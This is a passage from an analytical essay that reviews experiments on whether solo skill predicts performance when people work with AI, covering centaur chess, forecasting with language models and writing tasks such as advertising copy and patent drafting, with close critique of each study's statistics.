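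| Effect measured | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Centaur effect as share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's Elo on winning | 0.0048 | 0.0001 (*p* = 0.80) | 2% |
| Player's Elo on losing | −0.0040 | −0.0009 (*p* = 0.04) | 23% |
| Opponent's Elo on winning | −0.0060 | −0.0006 (*p* = 0.03) | 10% |
| Opponent's Elo on losing | 0.0030 | 0.0003 (*p* = 0.37) | 10% |

All four effects have the same direction in centaur games as in ordinary ones, but are about a tenth as large on average. Krakowski and colleagues call the effect on losing negligible, a reduction of about 0.01%. That is per Elo point, so a 183-point difference would reduce the risk by roughly 2 percentage points. In the 499 centaur games for which they knew the engine's rating, the effect of a player's Elo on losing was larger (−0.0016, *p* = 0.009).

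If a rating advantage shrinks to about a tenth of its size when both players have engines, a 200-point advantage in ordinary chess would be worth about 20 points. The weaker player's expected score would rise from 24% to 47%. In the straight-line model, *b* would be about −0.9.

One simple explanation is that the engines were much stronger than the players. The players' average rating was just over 1,800 and the engines' was 3,155. Ratings for people and engines are only roughly comparable, but if they are taken literally, the average player would score about one point in 2,400 games against the engine. Whether rated 1,800 or 2,000, a player will rarely be right to overrule the engine on chess grounds.

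### A record of success with engines

Players' earlier centaur results predicted their later ones, whereas their chess ratings barely did. Krakowski and colleagues gave each player a score for past performance in centaur tournaments. Players whose score was one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. A similar score for past engine tournaments predicted fewer losses in engine games (*p* = 0.035), though the sample was only 122 games.

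Predicting results from earlier results is somewhat circular, so the researchers also tested whether the number of different engines a player had used in earlier tournaments predicted success. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The number of centaur games played did not predict success, so tournament practice alone is an unlikely explanation. The engine's rating didn't predict it either, probably because everyone could get a strong engine cheaply or for free. But a good record could partly reflect fast hardware or a well-prepared database rather than the player. Krakowski and colleagues found no published explanation of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments.

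The study's summary calls the ability to work with engines "unrelated, or even negatively related" to traditional chess skill. The negative relation appears only in engine tournaments, where it is based on 84 observations and does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). People do not choose moves during those games, so little can be learned from the result about advising or overruling an AI. In centaur games, the relation was not distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.34).

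The regression behind both results also compares each player with the same player at other times. It tests whether players' records with engines get worse as their own Elo rises, not whether stronger players have worse records. The relation could be negative even if strong players make the best centaurs, for example if a player gives up ordinary tournaments to concentrate on engines.

Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of the centaur and engine tournaments. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1,994. That is modest for tournament winners but higher than the average for the whole sample, so it does not suggest that weaker chess players do better with engines.

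### Draws and self-selection

Draws make any difference between players harder to see. They accounted for 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Compared with ordinary games, centaur games also contained about a sixth as many moves that were much worse than the best one.

Two other results suggest that draws were not the main reason Elo lost its predictive power. Past centaur results predicted wins in the same 905 games in which Elo did not. Playing Black also reduced the odds of winning about as much in centaur games (a coefficient of −0.51) as in ordinary games (−0.53). If draws were the main reason, the advantage of moving first should have shrunk too.

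Because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none, Krakowski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For the link between chess ratings and results in centaur and engine games, the factors were above 20 in favour of no meaningful effect, which counts as strong evidence. For the link between chess ratings and a player's centaur record, the factor was only above 3. Comparing no effect with a large one can also favour no effect when the true effect is small, such as a tenth of the ordinary size.

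Self-selection is a more serious problem. If the best chess players avoided centaur tournaments, the study might miss the people whose skill would have helped most. Krakowski and colleagues reply that the best players were not avoiding these tournaments at the start. In 2005, the sample's average rating was 2,462 in centaur events and 2,487 in ordinary ones. Ratings diverged across formats only later, and they attribute this to strong players leaving once their skill had lost its value. They repeated the analysis using only data from 2005 to 2008 and report that the findings held.

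That reply deals with one kind of selection, but everyone in the study had also chosen to enter a centaur or engine tournament. Grandmasters may have entered because they were strong at chess, and amateurs like Stephen because they were unusually good with engines. Chess skill and skill with engines would then look less related among entrants than among chess players in general. An employer that assigned an AI to all its experts, including those with no interest in it, might find that solo skill mattered more than it did in the study.

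### Knowing when to overrule a stronger partner

A weaker chess player can improve on an engine only by recognising positions where the engine's move is worse than their own. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) used simulated teams to test how much chess skill this takes. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates human players and plays at about 1,900 Elo, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, called the manager, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

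In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The table shows their average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Player or team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 |
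| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

The chess expert was a strong version of Stockfish, which evaluated the two proposed moves. Searching much deeper made Stockfish play much better but hardly improved the team. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 if it had chosen its own moves.

Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert failed to allow for its teammates' weaknesses. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a move that wins only with perfect follow-up, which Maia and Leela would not find. A human expert could make the same mistake when deciding whether to accept an AI's plan for less skilled people to carry out.

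The trained manager was given only the position, not the proposed moves, and learned from the results of games which teammate to rely on in which kind of position. It still learned some chess. The researchers found that its network gave more weight to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it the rules. They take this as a sign that a centaur needs some knowledge of chess, but not more than the engine has. The comparison was not quite even, however, because the manager had trained with these teammates against this opponent, and the expert had not. A strong player who got to know the same teammates might have done better than either the manager or the expert.

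The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions. With the smallest difference in strength, both kinds of manager still beat Leela alone, and the chess expert now did better than the trained manager. With larger differences, neither improved on Leela. Yet the oracle, which could simulate how the game would continue after each move, still benefited considerably from sometimes following Maia. Maia still suggested useful moves, but they were rare and the realistic managers couldn't identify them.

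No people took part in the simulations, and unlike Stephen and Cramton, the two teammates could not discuss their reasons or explore a position together. The simulations therefore cannot establish how large a gap in strength human centaurs can overcome. They do show that knowing more about chess and knowing which partner to trust are separate abilities, and that both may fail when one partner is much stronger.

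### Centaurs as engines improved

By 2007, an engine playing alone could compete with centaurs. In June of that year, a 32-processor machine with no human partner came first in the main stage of the sixth PAL/CSS event, which had 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the final. The winning team combined expertise in engines and chess, since Vasik Rajlich, who developed the engine Rybka, played with Iweta Rajlich, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

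Regan and colleagues found that engines playing alone in 2013 earned a rating of 3,083 for the quality of their moves, close to the earlier centaurs' 3,106. They concluded that the centaurs' advantage had disappeared. But the earlier centaurs had used older engines, and centaurs in 2013 would have had the new ones. More direct evidence comes from a large freestyle tournament in 2017, where an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

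## Forecasters with a language model

By the end of the freestyle era, chess engines were so strong that a human partner had little to add. AI forecasters caught up with the best people only in 2026, so a skilled person may have had more to offer in the experiments on forecasting. Forecasting also suits these experiments because nobody knows the answers when participants make their predictions, so an AI can't have seen them in its training data. The outcomes later show who was right.

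### The Brier score

Forecasters often express a prediction as a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

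If an event has a true probability of *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part reflects how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. When the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, explain that scores of this kind reward calibration and discourage unjustified confidence. Because some events are harder to predict than others, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

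### A good assistant and a flawed one

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2023 experiment in which 991 online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide on 31 December. Each participant could consult one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster (someone with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

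The answers were quantities, not probabilities, so the researchers measured error as the distance from the true value, on a scale that made the six questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the flawed one, improvements of 24% and 28%. The flawed assistant did so well because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants gave numbers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the flawed assistant pushed people towards higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The researchers decided to test the effect of excluding the question only after seeing the data.

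Even the flawed assistant probably helped by giving people a rough sense of scale. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of flights, its answer was 46% too high. Yet the average error on that question was 0.03 among people who used it and 0.39 in the control group, where some guesses must have been far off. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from facts that participants lacked rather than from better judgment about the future.

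Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that less skilled forecasters would gain more, but they found no sign of this. The gains of the more skilled and less skilled halves differed by only 0.004 with the good assistant (*p* = 0.951) and 0.001 with the flawed one (*p* = 0.985).

This was a weak test because the measure of skill was very short. Participants gave probabilities for three events, such as a rise in the US petrol price above $4, and guessed the average answer of the other participants. In the control group, the half rated more skilled had an error only 0.06 lower on the main questions, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.232). With the good assistant, the difference in gain between the halves was −0.004, so *b* in the straight-line model is about −0.004 / 0.06 ≈ −0.07. But the standard error of the difference in gain was also 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval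 for *b* runs from about −2 to 2, even if the difference in skill is treated as exact. This interval is too wide to rule out even a reversed ranking (*b* below −1).

The experiment also doesn't show how people would have done without any chatbot. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and it had no internet access here, whereas current AI forecasters search the news before they answer.

### Professionals who discount an algorithm's advice

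Professional forecasters may use advice differently from online participants. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, compared lay people with national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. Studies of this kind ask for a first estimate, show some advice and then allow a revision. The influence of the advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

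A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Lay people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from a person. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

For example, suppose a forecaster's first estimate is 40%, an algorithm's is 80%, and the event happens. If the forecaster gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.5, the final forecast is 60% and its Brier score is 0.16. With a weight of 0.1, the forecast is 44% and the score is 0.31, a less accurate result.

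The radiologists also gave too little weight to AI predictions, but their experience did not reliably predict who would gain. The professionals' under-reliance is clearer evidence that expertise can reduce the benefit of advice. But it doesn't show that people who perform better alone gain less, because professionals are not always good forecasters. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster* that even subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own area.

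### A pilot study with prediction-market questions

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study that seems to support the claim that skill stops predicting people's results once they have AI assistance. Students and other adults in Berkeley forecast events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Each team of three worked on ten questions, but each person entered their own forecast. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four language models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

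Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, exploring what might upset the expected outcome while it supplied the data. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

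| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

All 42 people with AI averaged roughly 13.5, slightly better than people alone and much worse than the models alone. On average, there was a little augmentation and no synergy.

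Before forecasting, participants took cognitive ability tests and completed personality questionnaires. The next table gives the correlation of each trait with forecasting error, so a negative number means that people with more of the trait tended to be more accurate.

| Trait | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | about −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Fluid reasoning | about −0.45 | −0.08 |
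| Perspective-taking | about −0.45 | −0.32 |
| Curiosity | about −0.45 | −0.26 |
| Intellectual humility | −0.66 | −0.25 |

Ming concludes that AI decouples results from raw ability, and that traits such as perspective-taking determine who does better than the model. Perspective-taking was the only trait whose correlation with accuracy was statistically significant among people using AI (*p* = 0.04). But it also predicted accuracy without AI, so it is not a skill specific to working with AI. A questionnaire therefore cannot replace estimating collaborative ability separately from solo skill.

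The evidence that cognitive ability stopped mattering is weak. With 42 people, a correlation of −0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.21, and the difference between −0.45 and −0.10 could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.11). The true uncertainty is larger, because these calculations treat people as independent even though teammates discussed the same questions.

Cognitive ability is also only a stand-in for solo skill. The people with AI never forecast without it, so Ming could not compare anyone's results with and without it. Suppose solo skill correlates with assisted performance at 0.77, as in the earlier worked example, and that cognitive ability matters only through solo skill. Cognitive ability should then correlate with error at about −0.45 × 0.77, or −0.35, among people with AI. That is inside the confidence interval, so the pilot can't rule out that solo skill was still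 a good predictor of assisted performance.

The nine Validators also distort the correlations. Their scores were so bad and so varied that they account for roughly four-fifths of the variation in error among people with AI. The correlations for AI users therefore mostly reflect who became a Validator and how badly those nine people did. The Cyborgs, who did best, scored 1.7 standard deviations higher on cognitive ability than the other AI users, so ability does seem to have mattered. This is hard to reconcile with Ming's statement that ability did not predict who succeeded with AI.

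The pilot also cannot show that the style of use caused the results. Ming assigned the styles afterwards, based on how people had worked, so someone may have been labelled a Cyborg because they reasoned well about a question. The labels fit the scores poorly. If Automators had adopted the models' answers, they should have scored about as well as the models, but they scored 10.4, worse than the weakest model's 7.1. Validators scored worse than if they had answered 50% to everything, though with nine people the confidence interval (20.6 to 42.7) is too wide to be sure.

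Ming writes that Cyborgs "matched or exceeded" the market, but their average of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The Cyborgs may also have known the market's forecast, since Polymarket's prices are public, the paper mentions no measure to hide them, and the notes on how Cyborgs worked include asking what the market might be missing. Anyone who copied the price could have scored about 3.5 without any skill.

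A side experiment makes this possibility more worrying. Another 30 people worked with a weak model that Ming had retuned to ask questions instead of giving answers. About 30% of them became Cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These Cyborgs scored 4.2. The model gave no answers and failed every accuracy benchmark, so their accuracy must have come largely from their own reasoning or from other sources, yet people without AI scored much worse.

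The scores vary suspiciously little. The confidence interval for people alone, 14.4 to 15.0, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, even though each score averages only ten forecasts. Someone who always gives 70% to the outcome they favour scores 9 when right and 49 when wrong. If that person averages 14.7 in the long run, luck alone will give their ten-question scores a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Ming also excluded a participant with a score of −0.005, which suggests an error in the data or the calculation, because an average of squares cannot be negative. The pilot can at most supply hypotheses for a larger, preregistered study, which is how Ming presents it.

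### AI forecasters and the best people in 2026

The participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary forecasters. Whether the best forecasters can add anything to an AI depends partly on how they compare with it. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, with others from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated parity for November 2026, so progress was faster than expected.

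The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with forecasts from 2024, not with superforecasters working today. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

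Another problem with scores on the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had improved on that price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Their equal scores on these questions may therefore be partly due to both staying close to the market price.

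The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the Pros since 2024. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

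| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual Pros kept their lead for longer. Nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every individual bot in the spring, according to Metaculus, but only four did in the summer.

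Some forecasters have changed their minds about language models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents.

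People can still sometimes beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. But the superforecasters were more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, and results in different states tend to move together, so 16 races on one night are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions. The comparison also did not include an AI.

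### What a skilled forecaster can add

None of these comparisons measures how well a superforecaster does with help from a current AI. But parity suggests that a superforecaster can add more to the AI's forecasts than a chess player can add to a much stronger engine's play. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are not identical, the average of their forecasts will be more accurate than either one. If they are also unbiased, averaging reduces the expected squared error by (1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The reduction is 40% when *r* is 0.2 and 10% when *r* is 0.8.

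A second AI may be a poor substitute for a person here, because AI models tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some of the answers were probably in the models' training data, but the result hardly changed without the questions where this was likely.

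That figure exaggerates how similarly the models reason, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of all events happen and two forecasters pick random numbers between 40% and 60%, their errors will correlate at about 0.99, since both are wrong by about half and in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, which may have measured the correlation differently. All three models overestimated the likelihood of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared weakness. These models are old, and newer ones may differ.

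Shared errors can harm a group's forecast even when AI makes its members more accurate on average. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, people with the flawed assistant had an average error of 0.47, excluding the Bitcoin question, compared with 0.67 in the control group. But their median forecast had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group. Taking the median usually cancels out individual mistakes, but the assistant had probably pushed many people in the same wrong direction. A forecaster who always defers to the AI adds nothing to a group that uses the same AI, however skilled they are alone.

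Some evidence suggests that AI and human forecasts complement each other. Alur and colleagues tested their AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. But a market price combines the judgments of many people with money at stake, so the result may not hold for one expert. The result also came from combining the forecasts statistically, whereas a person working with an AI has to decide how far to move from its forecast on each question.

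People may have more to add on unusual kinds of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this carries over to other kinds, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are useful for decisions but hard to score, because only one of the possible election results happens. An organisation would therefore struggle to find out whether its best forecasters were improving on the AI's answers.

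## Writers with a language model

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but writing has no correct answer, so most experiments on writing rely on people to score the results, and those scores contain errors. A language model can also produce a complete draft, whereas the radiologists' AI supplied only probabilities. Writers can therefore hand over nearly all of the work or very little, and this choice affects whether experts gain or lose.

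### Office documents and short stories

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations. Everyone did the first without AI, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second. The grade on the first task measured solo skill. ChatGPT reduced the time people took by about 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by about 0.4, with weaker writers gaining most. The tool mainly replaced effort, with people doing less rough drafting and spending more of their time on ideas and editing.

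Better unaided writers still tended to do better with ChatGPT, but the correlation between the grades on the two pieces was about half as strong as in the control group. This comparison is needed because one grade is a noisy measure of skill, so the two grades would not match closely even without AI. If the noise was equally large in both groups, the true correlation between solo skill and assisted performance was about 0.5, and the better of two randomly chosen writers would stay ahead with ChatGPT about two-thirds of the time.

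Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, and others could first look at story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Before writing, the participants took a creativity test in which they listed words as unrelated to each other as possible. The AI's ideas helped low scorers on this test most and high scorers hardly at all, so the two groups' assisted stories got similar ratings. The experiment can't show whether the best unaided storytellers stayed best with AI, because listing unrelated words is a different skill from writing stories and each person wrote only one story.

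Later studies often use a person's job or grades as a stand-in for solo skill, and their results vary. AI Productivity's *AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 employees at IG Group, a trading firm, who wrote articles on investing. Twelve were web analysts who wrote such articles professionally, 26 worked in marketing and 40 in technology. AI made everyone much faster, but the people who knew the subject still produced better work. Anand and Idan (2026), *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted how much participants gained from AI when they studied a technical subject, but a separate measure of skill at working with AI did.

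AI doesn't always narrow the spread of results. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. AI raised the quality of the proposals but left the spread in quality about the same. This doesn't show whether the same people would do best with and without AI, because the spread could also stay the same if solo skill mattered less and some other ability mattered more.

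### When the model drafts and when it comments

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertising copy with and without a language model, and measured quality by the clicks the ads received on social media. For some writers, the model was a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the text. For others, it was a "sounding board" that commented on the writer's own draft. Ghostwriting made the experts' ads worse and did not significantly improve the non-experts' ads. Comments improved the non-experts' ads and narrowed the gap between them and the experts.

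From an analysis of the texts, Chen and Chan concluded that the ghostwriter's draft acted as an anchor, meaning that writers stayed too close to it. A simple formula shows how this could produce both results:

assisted quality = *S* + *k*(*A* − *S*)

Here *S* is the quality of the writer's own ad, *A* is the quality of the model's draft, and *k* is how closely the writer sticks to that draft, from 0 to 1. Suppose an expert's ad would get 20 clicks per thousand views, a non-expert's 14 and the model's 14. If both writers have a *k* of 0.5, the expert's ad drops to 17 clicks and the non-expert's stays at 14. When the model only comments on the writer's ad, the writer works from their own draft, so an expert can ignore a bad suggestion and lose little.

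The expert in this example is still ahead, but by 3 clicks instead of 6. When two writers start from equally good drafts and stick to them equally closely, anchoring can reduce the expert's lead, even to zero, but can't reverse it. Chen and Chan don't report non-experts overtaking experts among their main findings. So the experiment is good evidence that AI assistance can make experts do worse, but not that they end up behind non-experts.

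The result also depends on how good the model is. Staying close to the model's draft helps if the draft is better than anything the expert would write. Chen and Chan used a model from the early years of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a later study of advertising images, which found that ads created entirely by AI drew 19% more clicks, while using AI to modify existing ads brought no improvement. Images may differ from text, but the study suggests that it is sometimes better to give AI the whole job.

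Experts may also do worse with AI because they decide to stop sooner. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found that AI helped professional illustrators make quick progress at first but greatly reduced the benefit of further effort. Many accepted lower final quality to save time. If an illustrator can reach 85 points in two hours with AI, and eight more hours would add only three points, stopping is sensible even for someone who used to score 95. Such a loss is weak evidence about the illustrator's ability, and a client might prevent it by paying more for quality.

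*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals who could choose how to use AI. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work and pasted in the result. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to finish less of the task. Careful experts could therefore perform worse in an experiment with a short time limit than in a job where they had time to finish.

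### Replies to customers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and more than three million chats. An AI suggested replies and links to technical documents during each chat, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. Agents received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

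On average, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, reports that the least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30%, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly.

A likely reason is that the AI had learned from the chats of top performers. It suggested replies much like those the best agents would have written anyway, so weaker agents had more to gain from them. The best agents gained little from the tool, but their chats were valuable as training data.

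The top agents' slight loss of quality counts as a negative gain on that measure. But as with the law students who used GPT-4, whether the weaker performers caught up depends on how far behind they started.

### Patent lawyers over three months

The support agents kept part of their gain during outages, when the AI was unavailable, so some of them had apparently learned from it. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for similar lasting effects among patent lawyers. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes the experiment in detail in Korean. The researchers randomly chose 90 of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms to receive an AI drafting tool from Google for three months, and the other 43 worked without it. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience counted as seniors and the rest as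 juniors.

In the two drafting tasks, lawyers wrote part of a patent application for an imaginary invention. In the third task, called redlining, they corrected an AI-generated application full of errors, without using AI themselves. Patent lawyers check one another's drafts in a similar way for mistakes such as an unnecessary "must" that narrows what the patent protects. Attorneys at another firm scored all the work without knowing who had used AI. The table gives the AI group's lead in standard deviations of the control group's scores.

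| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (control, AI group) | AI group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, after 10 days | AI group | 35, 70 | 0.34, more for juniors |
| Drafting, after 90 days | AI group | 31, 67 | 0.38, more for juniors |
| Redlining, after 90 days | Nobody | 29, 62 | 0.45 for seniors, none on average for juniors |

Juniors therefore gained more while they had the AI, but only seniors improved on average without it. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, juniors who had used the AI had more high scores on redlining than those who had not, but also more low scores.

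But the evidence that seniors learned more than juniors is weak. Only 24 juniors completed the redlining task, 7 of them in the control group. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about ±0.9 for the juniors' result and ±0.5 for the seniors', so the juniors could have improved as much as the seniors did. Statistical adjustments can narrow these margins, but probably not enough to settle the comparison. The same calculation gives margins of about ±0.4 for the drafting results, but two separate drafting tasks gave similar results.

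An earlier redlining score for each lawyer would have helped correct for chance differences between such small groups. The plan Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* included redlining in both rounds and allowed for up to 350 participants. Google ran and paid for the study, employed six of its seven authors, and had patent work with all the firms. The company has an obvious interest in the finding that AI improves drafts, but less in the finding that juniors did not learn.

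Nobody in the AI group completed a drafting task without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the best unaided drafters were still the best when they used AI. The redlining result is more relevant to overseers because the lawyers were looking for errors in AI-written work. But they did this without AI, so the result measures a change in solo skill and doesn't show who would check such work best with AI.

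Junior lawyers might also learn more if they used AI earlier in their work. In a 2026 trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, those who used AI from the start later did better, even without it, than those who used it only for final editing. Midwest Frontier AI describes the trial, and Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, discusses the results in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

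### Raters and scales

Most of these results depend on scores from raters, who may reward fluent prose even when the content is poor. Suppose a rater gives up to 5 points for substance and up to 5 for fluency. A junior gets 2 for each, and a senior gets 4 for each. If AI raises everyone's fluency to 5 but doesn't change the substance, the junior's total rises by 3 points and the senior's by 1. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, so *b* in the straight-line model is −0.5, even though the senior still leads by 2 points in substance.

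Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that a polished sentence in a patent can still have the wrong technical meaning or fail to cover the intended invention. The patent experiment's raters scored accuracy and legal strength separately from clarity. Separate scores help only if clear writing doesn't make raters think a draft is more accurate than it is.

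Agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias. Park reports that the correlation between two raters' scores in the patent experiment was between 0.47 and 0.59. At those levels, about 26% to 36% of the variation in their average score comes from disagreement and other noise. More raters would reduce the noise, but the bias would remain if they all liked the model's style.

Concealing who used AI doesn't solve the problem either. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that, according to current and former lawyers at Google and Meta, experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. The AI may write better patents, or its prose may make a better impression. *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI-drafted patents, points out that a patent's long-term value depends on matters such as litigation, which nobody can judge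 from the initial application.

A scale with a maximum score creates a different error. The patent raters scored each criterion from 1 to 5. Suppose AI improves every draft by one point, so that the true *b* is 0. A junior who would have scored 3 rises to 4, but a senior who would have scored 4.6 can rise only to 5. The senior seems to gain 0.4 points instead of 1, so the estimated *b* is about −0.4.

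If enough people reach the top of the scale, skill can seem to stop mattering, but a maximum score can't put an expert below a novice whose work is worse. A bias towards fluent prose can do that if juniors submit the model's draft unchanged, seniors rewrite it in a plainer style, and raters prefer the model's prose. Evidence of a reversal in writing would therefore be more convincing if it came from a measure such as a count of factual errors rather than from general impressions of quality. Chen and Chan measured clicks, which avoids both problems, although catchy ads may get more clicks than honest ones.

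### Texts that grow more alike

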